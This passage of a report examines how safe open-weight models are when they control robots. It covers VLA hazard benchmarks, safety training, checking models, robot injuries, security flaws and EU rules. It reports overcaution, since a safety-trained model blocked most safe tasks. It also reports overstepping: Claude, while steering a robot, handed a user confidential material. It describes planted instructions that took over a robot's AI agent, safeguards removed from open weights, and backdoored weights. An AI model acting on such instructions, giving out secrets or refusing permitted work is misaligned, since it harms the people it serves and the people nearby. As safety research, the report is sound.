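A planner can at least refuse some of the time. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs on pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that need almost the same movement, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. They fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only. Early in training, the models completed few tasks of either kind. As they improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the dangerous ones.

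The strongest model, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. It failed at dangerous tasks mostly through clumsiness rather than caution, since it reached the point just before the harm in 61% of attempts. Results were similar on a real arm, where π0 completed 46% of safe tasks and 39.6% of dangerous ones. In tests that used a soft mannequin as a baby, it completed 89% of safe handovers to the baby and 82% of dangerous ones.

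In those pairs, a careful observer could see the danger in the scene. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) studied requests in which only the reason was harmful. Karne and Balaji added a sentence giving the speaker's reason to five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove. In the implied version, the speaker says that the cat always settles on the stovetop and should learn to stay off. In the second version, the speaker says that the hot surface will burn the cat's paws, and in the third, the speaker states an intention to burn them. The table shows how often the VLA π0.5 completed the task, how many instructions three checking models flagged, and how many instructions people recognised as harmful.

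| Reason given | Task completed | Flagged by checking models | Recognised by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 97.1% | 0% | 10% |
| Harm implied | 95.4% | 0–6% | 82% |
| Harm stated as a fact | 96.6% | 0–33% | 96% |
| Harm announced as the aim | 95.4% | 92–98% | 100% |

The reason made almost no difference to π0.5. Another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of the 560 runs that included a reason. It failed even when the reason was harmless, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. A buyer who tested it only with harmful requests could mistake these failures for caution.

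Karne and Balaji also tested whether the networks internally distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on a network's internal numbers and measured how often it scored a harmful instruction above a harmless one. For implied harm, it did so 99% of the time with the vision-language model that π0.5 is descended from, and about 79% of the time with π0.5 itself. The information may have moved to a place the classifier didn't check, and word choice alone nearly separated the two groups of instructions. The study also covers just one kitchen and two VLAs. Still, it suggests that robot training can unintentionally weaken a model's sensitivity to harm.

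People who download a model's weights can also deliberately remove its safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of models altered this way are on Hugging Face.

### Training a VLA to hold back

One remedy is to add a penalty for danger to the training. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, does this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions and learns from a score. Constrained training of this kind generally solves the problem:

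$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\theta)\le d$$

$J_r$ is the average reward for completing tasks, $J_c$ is the average safety cost, for example from collisions, and $d$ is the most cost the developer will accept. In practice, the computer combines the two into one score:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\theta\; J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta)-d\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily risky behaviour is penalised. It rises while the average cost is above $d$ and falls when the cost is below $d$.

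The limit is weak because it applies to an average. If $d$ is 1, a robot could meet it with a safety cost of 0 in 990 runs and 100 in another ten. *VLSA* (2025) adds that nothing enforces the limit while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to improve on this by estimating whether the robot can still avoid danger and training it to recover when it is close to losing that ability. Across five benchmarks, it cut the safety cost by 57% on average, and its success rate was 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's.

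Constraints like these suit physical skills well because they change how a robot moves without taking away the skill. But they generally depend on quantities a computer can measure. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA using the predicted risk of collision, but a robot could carry a knife to a child without colliding with anything.

Chen and colleagues trained a model to respond to the meaning of instructions by adding recordings of a robot that starts a dangerous task, then withdraws, to its training data. On the real arm, this reduced the share of dangerous tasks completed from 39.6% to 0.4%, while safe tasks were completed about as often as before. This is the most encouraging result for VLAs, but the five kinds of danger were known in advance. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that looked and sounded very similar, such as safe and dangerous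 handovers to a baby.

Safety training can make a robot too cautious to be useful. After Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 40,000 safety examples, it accepted no harmful requests in the image sequences, but it also blocked or restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks. When it could have corrected a mistake itself, it called for a person 55.6% of the time, compared with 7.1% before the training. If a care home's robot kept calling the night staff about mistakes it could correct itself, the home would soon look for another model.

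An owner who installs any of these models unchanged gets the safety training by default. But the firm will usually fine-tune the model on its own laundry baskets, and ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty for unsafe actions and no recordings of a robot backing away. Unless the firm adds these or tests the robot again afterwards, it can't assume that the robot is still as cautious.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) instead uses the large model to interpret the scene and a tiny network, with two layers of 32 units, to choose the final action. Software can mathematically check a network this small across most of its possible inputs, and a backup program corrects unsafe actions elsewhere. The system had no safety violations in tests that included a simulated Unitree Go2 and a version built on SmolVLA. An owner couldn't simply delete the small network, because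 the robot needs it to choose actions, but could train a replacement. The method covers collisions and boundaries but doesn't judge what an instruction means.

### Separate checking models

A checking model reads the instruction, and sometimes the camera image, and stops the robot if it detects danger. Karne and Balaji tested three such models, including Meta's Llama Guard 3, all of which were built for chat and read only text. When the harm was implied, π0.5 completed the task without a warning in 87% to 95% of runs.

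The researchers then made the checkers more sensitive, using harmless robot instructions to set the threshold. When the checkers wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of these instructions, they still missed 50% to 90% of the implied-harm runs. For most of the checkers to miss fewer than half of those runs, they had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions. A robot that takes 200 harmless orders a day would then wrongly stop about 20 times.

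Adding images helps with visible dangers. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger open model, to check the scene about every 20 steps. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every case of property damage, such as throwing away valuables. It also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. Images would help less with the cat, which may not be in the room when someone asks the robot to use the stove.

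Checking models suit physical skills because they can block one use of a movement and allow another. They also work with any VLA, so the care-home firm could add one without retraining its robot. But the firm would have to choose to add it, and Qwen3-VL-32B's weights take up 16 GB even at 4 bits per weight, which is most of a 24 GB graphics card.

### Leaving out dangerous material

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. An owner can't switch off this safeguard, because the model never contained the knowledge. But if some customers legitimately need that knowledge, the developer has to train a separate model for them, which is expensive.

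*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper alternative, developed at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. The method adds a small set of neurons to the network for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, for example, the model uses both its general weights and its virology weights to predict the next word, but training changes mainly the virology weights. The developer can later delete those neurons, which removes most of the model's virology knowledge.

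The tests used a model with 800 million parameters and covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a subject worked nearly as well as never training on it. Further training on harmful material restored little of the missing ability. A method for suppressing knowledge in a finished model failed almost completely after the same training. When half the training data had no subject labels, the modular method removed knowledge better than filtering did. The results held for models of up to five billion parameters.

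Before an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive parts, because an owner who received the whole model could keep them. Anthropic, which opposes a ban on open-weight models, mentions the research as a possible way to make them safer. But the method hasn't been used in any of Anthropic's own products, and the company says it is "not sure it ever will be."

Filtering dangerous material out of training data works poorly for physical skills. A developer can remove virology without losing cookery because few recipes discuss viruses, but cutting bread and stabbing someone both require a robot to grip a knife and push. Chen and colleagues' VLAs learned to do dangerous tasks from safe demonstrations alone, so there was no dangerous material to filter out. Removing the shared skill would also stop the robot from doing the useful tasks people buy it for.

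Removing knowledge from the planner could make a robot more dangerous. A planner that has never learned what ammonia and bleach produce can't warn a cleaner who asks it to mix them. Filtering might work for a few specialised skills that a household robot doesn't need, such as aiming a gun. But it wouldn't have stopped the motorised rifle, because the rifle's aiming software was separate from the language model.

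## Accidents, hacking and deliberate harm

Robots can harm people by accident, because an outsider has taken control, or because the owner intends it. Most published cases are accidents or security flaws, and none of the accounts attributes the harm to an open-weight model. But reports of robot accidents usually identify the robot and seldom the language model, so an open-weight model could have been involved without the public knowing.

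### Accidents with humanoids and robot dogs

Most of the recent reports concern humanoids from Unitree, which sells thousands of them.

| Date | Place | What the robot did | What it was doing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (reported) | A test in China | Kicked an engineer | Copying a person's movements |
| March 2026 | A festival in Shanxi | Hit a child with its arm | A dance routine |
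| 1 June 2026 | An amusement park in Urumqi | Kicked a boy in the stomach | A martial-arts show |
| August 2026 (reported) | A museum in Xiangyang | Kicked a five-year-old girl in the face | A martial-arts show |

The girl in Xiangyang lost four teeth, and her family settled with the museum's operator, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes the engineer's case. Both pages are from a public AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, so some details may be wrong.

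In Urumqi, a robot, probably a G1, performed near children without clear barriers, according to the AI Incident Database. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), which also describes the earlier injury in Shanxi, reports that the robot hit a boy who leaned in close during a spinning kick. The boy was not seriously injured. His mother criticised the staff for responding slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. Nobody has established the exact cause of the kick, but the AI Incident Database lists both motion-control and remote-operation systems as possibly involved.

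If the robot was playing back a fixed routine, its software may have worked as intended when the robot completed a kick and hit a child who was in the way. A fence would have prevented the injury whatever model the robot was running.

Humanoids can also hurt people by falling. A G1 lost its balance at a show in 2026 and injured a man's nose (Malayil, *Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks child during public demonstration in China*). The closest case to a robot-dog accident was the near miss in Project Fetch, where the team was using Claude, a proprietary model.

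These cases aren't enough to calculate an accident rate, because nobody publishes how many hours humanoids spend near people, and minor injuries probably go unreported. Most humanoids are also used in entertainment and research, so the cases are little guide to what would happen in bedrooms.

### What 99% reliability means

The care-home firm's robot would work beside frail people all day, so even a low error rate matters. At 99% reliability, the robot in Rachman and colleagues' example makes 100 errors in its 10,000 daily movements, though few errors hurt anyone. If $n$ is the number of movements a day, $r$ the reliability and $q$ the share of errors that injure someone, then:

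$$\text{injuries per day}=n\,(1-r)\,q$$

The table assumes 10,000 movements a day and, purely for illustration, one injury for every 1,000 errors.

| Reliability per movement | Errors per day | Average time between injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 10 days |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100 days |
| 99.99% | 1 | 2.7 years |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 27 years |

A single care home might be satisfied with one injury in 2.7 years. But if 100 homes used the same robot and weights, there would be an injury at one of them about every ten days.

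It also takes a long time to show that a robot is this safe. If a robot injures nobody for $D$ days, its owner can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/D$ injuries a day. To show a rate below one injury in 1,000 days, the firm would need about 3,000 days without an injury, which would take more than eight years with one robot or a month with 100. Installing new weights would restart the count. Corsi and colleagues consider it infeasible to establish "five nines" (99.999%) by testing alone, and add that failures may appear in conditions that the tests did not cover.

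Robot models are well short of these figures. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* puts their typical success rate in controlled tests at 80% to 90% of tasks, each involving many movements. The institute, a new non-profit, expects developers to fix such obvious failures because nobody would buy the robots otherwise. It worries more about robots that do very well in tests and then cause harm in a situation nobody tried. This is a particular concern with downloaded weights because the firm may be the only one to have tested that model on that robot in that building.

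### Limits on force and speed

A safety function is a part of the robot, separate from the model, that limits force or speed or brings the robot to a safe state. It reduces $q$, the share of errors that injure someone, but does not change the error rate $r$. Because it acts on the robot's movement, it works the same way whether the command came from a downloaded model, a hosted model or a person with a hand-held controller.

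Slowing a robot down is very effective because the energy of a moving part, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, rises with the square of its speed. An arm with a moving mass of 3 kg carries 1.5 joules at one metre per second. At a quarter of that speed it carries 0.09 joules, a sixteenth as much. The motor controllers can also cap how hard the arm pushes if it traps someone against a wall.

ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for industrial robots that work beside people, gives a maximum force for each part of the body. For sustained pressure, the limit is 110 newtons on the abdomen and 65 on the face. The limit for a brief blow to the abdomen is twice as high. Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons. If that figure is right, the kick in Urumqi was within the limit for a worker's abdomen, yet experts in Lim's article warn that such a force can damage a small child's organs. The specification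 was written for adult workers, so a care home would need lower limits for its residents.

Force limits also can't account for what the robot is holding. A slow arm that stays within its force limit can still cut someone with a knife or spill hot coffee on them.

### Keeping a distance

A robot can move faster if it reliably stops before anyone reaches it. The industrial robot standards give a formula for the distance this requires. Slightly condensed, it is:

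$$S=v_h\,(T_r+T_s)+v_r\,T_r+B+C+Z$$

$S$ is the smallest safe distance between the person and the robot. The person approaches at speed $v_h$. The standards assume this is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, unless the robot measures it. $T_r$ is the time the system needs to detect the person and react, and $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop. During the reaction time the robot may still be moving towards the person at speed $v_r$, and it covers a distance $B$ while braking. $C$ allows for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

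Suppose a robot moves its arm at one metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes. With 0.2 metres for $C$ and $Z$ together, the distance is:

$$S=1.6\times 0.4+1.0\times 0.1+0.15+0.2=1.09\ \text{metres}$$

Those times assume a dedicated sensor, such as a laser scanner, that can stop the robot directly. If the robot can react only when its VLA starts a new block of actions, detection could take a second longer. The person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so the extra second increases the distance by 2.6 metres, to 3.69 metres. If detection depended on a hosted planner that takes three seconds to respond, the distance would be 8.89 metres, which is longer than most bedrooms. The sensor should therefore be able to stop the robot without waiting for the model.

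Slowing the robot reduces the required separation distance less than it reduces the force of a collision, because most of that distance comes from the person's own walking. A separation rule also can't apply while the robot is handing someone a glass of water, so the robot has to rely on force limits then.

Corsi and colleagues' small safety network, which chooses the robot's final action, similarly separates sensing from understanding. In the indoor tests, it received eleven laser distance readings and a summary from the large model. The mathematical check covered every summary the large model could send, so in the situations that passed the check, the large model's misreading of the scene shouldn't cause a collision. The researchers also moved the system from simulation to a real wheeled robot without retraining it. The guarantee still depends on accurate laser readings and allows for a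 small probability of error.

### Why switching off a humanoid is dangerous

Pressing the emergency stop on a fixed industrial arm normally cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the joints still. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so it falls if an emergency stop cuts their power.

A G1 weighs about 35 kg. If its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules, more than 100 times the energy of a 3 kg arm moving at one metre per second. An emergency stop that makes the robot fall could turn a light bump into a serious injury for a resident standing next to it.

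The robot needs to reach a stable posture before it loses power. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Kneeling takes time and requires working motors, sensors and software, so it may fail in the emergency that calls for it. A robot carrying hot soup or supporting a resident's weight should first finish putting down the soup or steadying the person, but a simple stop button triggers the same response whatever the robot is doing. A four-legged robot can reach a stable posture more easily because it stands lower and can lie down.

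### Which limits an owner can switch off

| Limit | Where it is | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motors, light limbs and padding | The robot's body | Someone who rebuilds the robot |
| Force and speed caps | The maker's built-in software | Someone who can alter that software |
| Forbidden areas and slower speeds near people | Settings or the owner's program | The owner |
| A checking model | The owner's computer | The owner |
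| Emergency stop | A button, often with separate wiring | Someone who disconnects it |

An accident in the United States on 24 May 2019 shows how two of these can fail together. A worker was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless machine that moves goods around a factory. Someone had changed the vehicle's software to treat a previously closed area as free. The vehicle set down a pallet of tiles there and trapped the worker against another pallet, dislocating and fracturing the worker's hip. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* adds that a colleague tried the rear emergency stop and it failed. No language model was involved, but the owner of a robot with downloaded weights could make the same change to its settings just as easily.

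Built-in software is harder to change, but its protections sometimes fail. *CVE-2026-1442* (National Vulnerability Database, 2026), an official US record of a security flaw, reports that outsiders could alter Unitree's software updates and the robots would still accept them. The flaw appeared to affect every model the company was selling in late February 2026. An owner or a criminal might use it to remove a speed limit. This connection between physical safety and computer security gets too little attention. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and far fewer with security, and that research had been slow to adopt the main safety standards.

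### Security flaws in household robots

In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that identified him as its owner (Lichtenberg, 2026). The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch their cameras, listen through their microphones and view floor plans of the homes.

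Azdoufal reported the flaw through a news site and didn't exploit it. DJI told Popular Science that it had already found the problem itself in late January (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*). The company fixed the flaw with automatic updates on 8 and 10 February. According to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), DJI patched another weakness, involving the vacuum's PIN code, by the end of February and paid an unnamed researcher $30,000 for a single discovery.

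US agencies cited this flaw in July 2026 when they restricted new foreign-made robots. FindLaw identifies the robot as the Romo, and Deseret News (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the exposed data included "detailed maps of consumers' homes". A law firm summary, K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), refers to thousands of robots inside American homes, but Popular Science's figure covers all 24 countries. The case shows that an outsider could have spied on thousands of households, but not that a foreign government did so.

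However, strangers have taken over household robots to harass people. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says hackers took control of Ecovacs vacuums in several US cities, chased pets with them and shouted obscenities through the speakers until the owners unplugged them. The hackers needed no language model to do this.

### Security flaws in humanoids and robot dogs

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a method of taking complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and G1 and H1 humanoids over Bluetooth. The robots shared the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who had the keys and was within range could get in. An infected robot could then infect others nearby automatically. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the researchers first contacted Unitree in May and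 that the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

At the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, one team also showed that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 with an internet connection. Chaos Communication Congress' *Skynet Starter Kit* explains that the team also attacked the robots' built-in AI agent, using planted instructions to gain full control of the robot's computer. In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two ways to take over the education version of the G1, which the care-home firm would probably need in order to install its own model. One attack starts over Bluetooth and the other from the local network. The Hacker News could not identify an update that fixes either (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639*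 (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the second flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity.

The G1 is also designed to send data to outside servers. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that it transmitted sensor and status information every 300 seconds without notifying the operator. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) traces the traffic to servers in China and adds that the robot receives updates and commands over its outside connections.

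Almost all of these weaknesses were in Bluetooth connections, servers and built-in software, and would have existed whatever model the robot was running. The exception is the attack on the built-in AI agent. A downloaded planner could have the same weakness, for example if it reads a note on a resident's table and treats it as an order.

### Deliberate misuse so far

The motorised rifle that OpenAI cut off in January 2025 used a hosted proprietary model. Malayil mentions an experiment in the United States in which a humanoid called Max fired a BB gun at its owner, but doesn't name the model. The Ecovacs intruders controlled the robots remotely. Claude refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text, but the Physical AI Safety Institute describes a test in which Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave it to a user who had asked for it.

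None of these is a confirmed case of someone using open weights to hurt a person with a robot. Such attacks may be hard or unattractive, or few people may own suitable robots yet. The rifle and Max became public because their builders publicised them, which someone planning a real attack probably wouldn't do.

### What an attacker can do without open weights

Judging the added risk means comparing open weights with the other ways of controlling a robot.

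| Method | Skill needed | Can it run without an operator? | Who outside could notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Little | No | The robot's maker, if the robot is online |
| Ordinary program | Considerable, though coding models help | Yes, in situations the programmer expected | The robot's maker, if the robot is online |
| Hosted proprietary model | Some | Yes | The model's developer, and perhaps the maker |
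| Open-weight model on a local computer | Some | Yes | The robot's maker, if the robot is online |

Remote control would currently work best for a single attack. The teams in Project Fetch could retrieve the ball only with the hand-held controller, and the VLA π0 was too clumsy to complete most of the dangerous tasks in its tests. A robot that drops things and misses its target is a poor weapon, even though an attacker can tolerate more failures than a care home can. Many people who want to hurt someone also have simpler and cheaper means than a $13,600 robot.

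Proprietary models have also removed much of the need for skill in programming robots, as Claude Opus 4.7's work with the Go2 showed. A program written with such a model can then run offline, and the model's developer will have seen only what looks like an ordinary robotics project. People could therefore still run robots unobserved even if open robot models were withheld.

### How downloaded models can lower the risk

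Running a model locally keeps a care home's footage from the model's developer and from anyone who breaks into the developer's servers. This matters more for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot has to keep its cameras on to move. But running the model locally protects residents only if the robot itself doesn't send data to outside servers. A G1 that does so every five minutes would continue after the firm replaced its model. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who heads a robot security company, advises owners of Unitree robots to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth, and told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

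A local model also removes one way for an outsider to command the robot. A criminal who took over a hosted planner might control every robot that relied on it, much as one login gave access to thousands of Romos. With local models, the criminal would have to attack each site separately. Attackers on the robot's own network remain a danger. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) records that some versions of the Go2 accepted programs from other devices on the same local network without checking who sent them. A visitor on the care home's Wi-Fi might have been able to use such a flaw even if the robot had no internet connection.

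Both benefits come from running the model locally, so a proprietary model locked inside the robot can also provide them. The industry may move towards local models whether or not anyone publishes weights. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026) summarises an argument that the US restrictions will push companies towards smaller models on site, but cautions that no figures yet show this happening. It also notes that robots already handle motor control and safety supervision locally.

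Open weights let researchers outside the developer inspect a model's internals, which they can't do through an ordinary API. Karne and Balaji used access to a model's weights to measure how robot training weakened its internal response to harmful instructions. The founders of the Physical AI Safety Institute used similar access to study how VLAs represent meaning, and found that some of what a model learned from text survives its robot training. Attackers can study the weights too, and an input that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Still, independent research on robots has depended heavily on access. Mayoral-Vilches explains that security researchers concentrate on Unitree largely because they can afford its robots. Owners know about UniPwn because of those researchers' work.

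### How downloaded models can raise the risk

The skill barrier is lower for open weights than for other tools because people can share modified models. One capable person could train away a model's refusals, or fine-tune a VLA to perform a harmful task, and upload the result. Others would only need to download the file and connect a supported robot. With a hosted model, each of them would have to get around the developer's safeguards, and the developer could block any method it discovered.

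Faults in downloaded models are also hard to repair. DJI's central servers created the Romo flaw, but they let DJI fix it for everyone within days, without customers having to do anything. The developer of an open model can't update copies that others have downloaded. If a popular open VLA made robots move dangerously whenever a walking frame came into view, robots running old copies might keep doing so for years. Someone could also deliberately train a hidden fault into a model's weights before sharing them, and a firm that downloaded the weights couldn't find the fault by inspecting them.

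The lack of provider records would matter most after an attack. OpenAI could connect the rifle to an account. If a robot had run on downloaded weights, investigators would need to recover its computer to look for logs, which the owner might have erased or never kept. Investigators could still trace the robot through its serial number, sales records or the parts left behind.

These risks are small today mainly because the models are clumsy, but they may improve. A person can remotely control only one robot well at a time, so an attack with ten robots needs about ten operators, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. A capable enough open model would let one person direct all ten. The robots alone would cost about $136,000, which would deter most individuals but not a criminal group or a small militia. Hosted models could make the same attack possible, but their developers would have a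 chance to notice ten robots receiving the same strange instructions.

RAND, an American research organisation, warns that highly capable AI in mobile, dexterous robots with their own computers could become a systemic vulnerability. It discusses banning some combinations of abilities in civilian robots, but finds few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that wouldn't damage economic competitiveness. It prefers robots that are designed for safety from the start and for narrower jobs. Weaker arms would make a robot safer whichever model it ran, but would also leave it unable to help a resident out of bed.

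## AI laws aimed at the model

The European Union, China and a few US states have laws that apply to an AI model itself, regardless of which machine it later controls. Most of these laws place duties on the company that trained the model, and the strictest duties apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing. The models in commodity robots are usually small, and the people who install them rarely train their own from scratch.

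### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, such as a chatbot or a complete robot, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes an amending regulation that has applied since 27 July 2026. It changed how the system rules affect robots, since the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, as Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. But it did not delay enforcement of the model rules, which began on 2 August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

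The model rules apply to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, free or for a price. If Alibaba uploads one of its models to Hugging Face, Alibaba is the provider. The table lists a provider's duties, taken from the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
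|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights | No | No | Yes |

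Alibaba publishes Qwen3-VL-4B, the base of several robot models, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so it can skip most of the documentation required of model developers. A copyright policy and a data summary would not help the care-home firm judge whether its robot is safe. The firm would get more use from the information a developer must publish to qualify for the open-source exemption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this includes the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means of building it into a product.

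The licence for Unitree's January VLA forbids commercial use, so Unitree could not claim the relief if that model counted as general-purpose. The European Commission does accept narrow licence terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. A developer could therefore forbid the use of its model on armed robots and still keep the relief.

If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market takes over as the model's provider. A company that missed the exclusion could become a provider by accident and have to document a model it had not trained.

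The Commission's AI Office can demand information, test a model, order its provider to reduce a risk or recall the model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A recall would not remove the care home's downloaded copy. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the office has also opened a complaints channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The firm could use it to report a developer that broke the rules.

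So far the office has concentrated on large developers. Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, reports that by 29 August the office had requested information about systemic risks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers these cases, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development. The same exclusion could apply to an unreleased robot model being tested in a laboratory.

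### How much computing a robot model takes

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. For ordinary language models, the European Commission suggests this estimate:

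$$C\approx 6\,P\,D$$

$C$ is the number of operations, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the computer works out how to correct the parameters.

Alibaba has said that it trained its Qwen3 language models on 36 trillion tokens, and the Commission uses the same count in two of its worked examples. For a model with four billion parameters, this gives:

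$$C\approx 6\times(4\times10^{9})\times(3.6\times10^{13})\approx 8.6\times10^{23}$$

If Alibaba needed another two trillion tokens to teach the model to process images, the total would rise only to about $9.1\times10^{23}$ operations. The base model's training compute is therefore about nine times the threshold for a general-purpose model, but less than a tenth of the $10^{25}$ operations that would create a presumption of systemic risk.

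A model of the same design would need about 46 billion parameters to reach $10^{25}$ operations with this much data. At 4 bits each, its weights would almost fill a 24 GB graphics card, taking up 23 GB, so most models that can run beside a robot are below the threshold. Some much larger planners are also below it. Moonshot AI trained its original Kimi K2, from 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and counting only those in use gives about $3\times10^{24}$ operations.

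The count can also leave out training that gave a small model its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. The European Commission doesn't require the developer to count the operations used to train the larger model, so a small planner could gain some of a much larger model's skill while staying below $10^{25}$ operations.

The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, so it might designate a large planning model that many robots depend on. The developer would then have to report serious injuries that the model caused, even indirectly, but could report only those it learned about. A four-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be designated, even if it outperforms GPT-6 Astra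 at pointing to a spot on a table.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the $10^{25}$ threshold because tens of models would soon pass it. Raising the threshold would spare some large developers but would not affect models as small as Qwen3-VL-4B.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

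A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's rough test, this happens when the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. For the four-billion-parameter base, that threshold is about $2.9\times10^{23}$ operations.

The table applies the formula to the care-home firm's 20 hours of recordings and to two robot makers' data. The estimates are rough and assume four billion parameters, 30 time steps a second, 1,000 tokens per step and a single pass through the recordings.

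| Training | Hours of recordings | Operations | Share of the amount that makes a new provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The care-home firm | 20 | $5\times10^{19}$ | 0.02% |
| Unitree's WLA-1.0 | 2,500 | $6.5\times10^{21}$ | 2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 110,000 | $2.9\times10^{23}$ | 99% |

Even if the firm trained on its recordings a hundred times, it would use less than 2% of the compute needed to make it a provider.

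Xiaomi's result is so close to the threshold that it could easily be on either side. The Commission wants providers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%, and the assumptions here are much rougher than that. For example, if Xiaomi used only every third camera frame, its total would fall by two thirds. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet the threshold, but the largest robot developers may already be near it. A developer that met it would have limited duties, mainly to document the changes, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data.

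### Is a robot model general-purpose?

These duties apply only to general-purpose models, and a VLA may not be one. A VLA that outputs only joint positions produces no language, images or video, so it fails the European Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model. The Commission's closest example to such a VLA is a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations to play chess or video games, which also chooses actions. The Commission considers that model out of scope.

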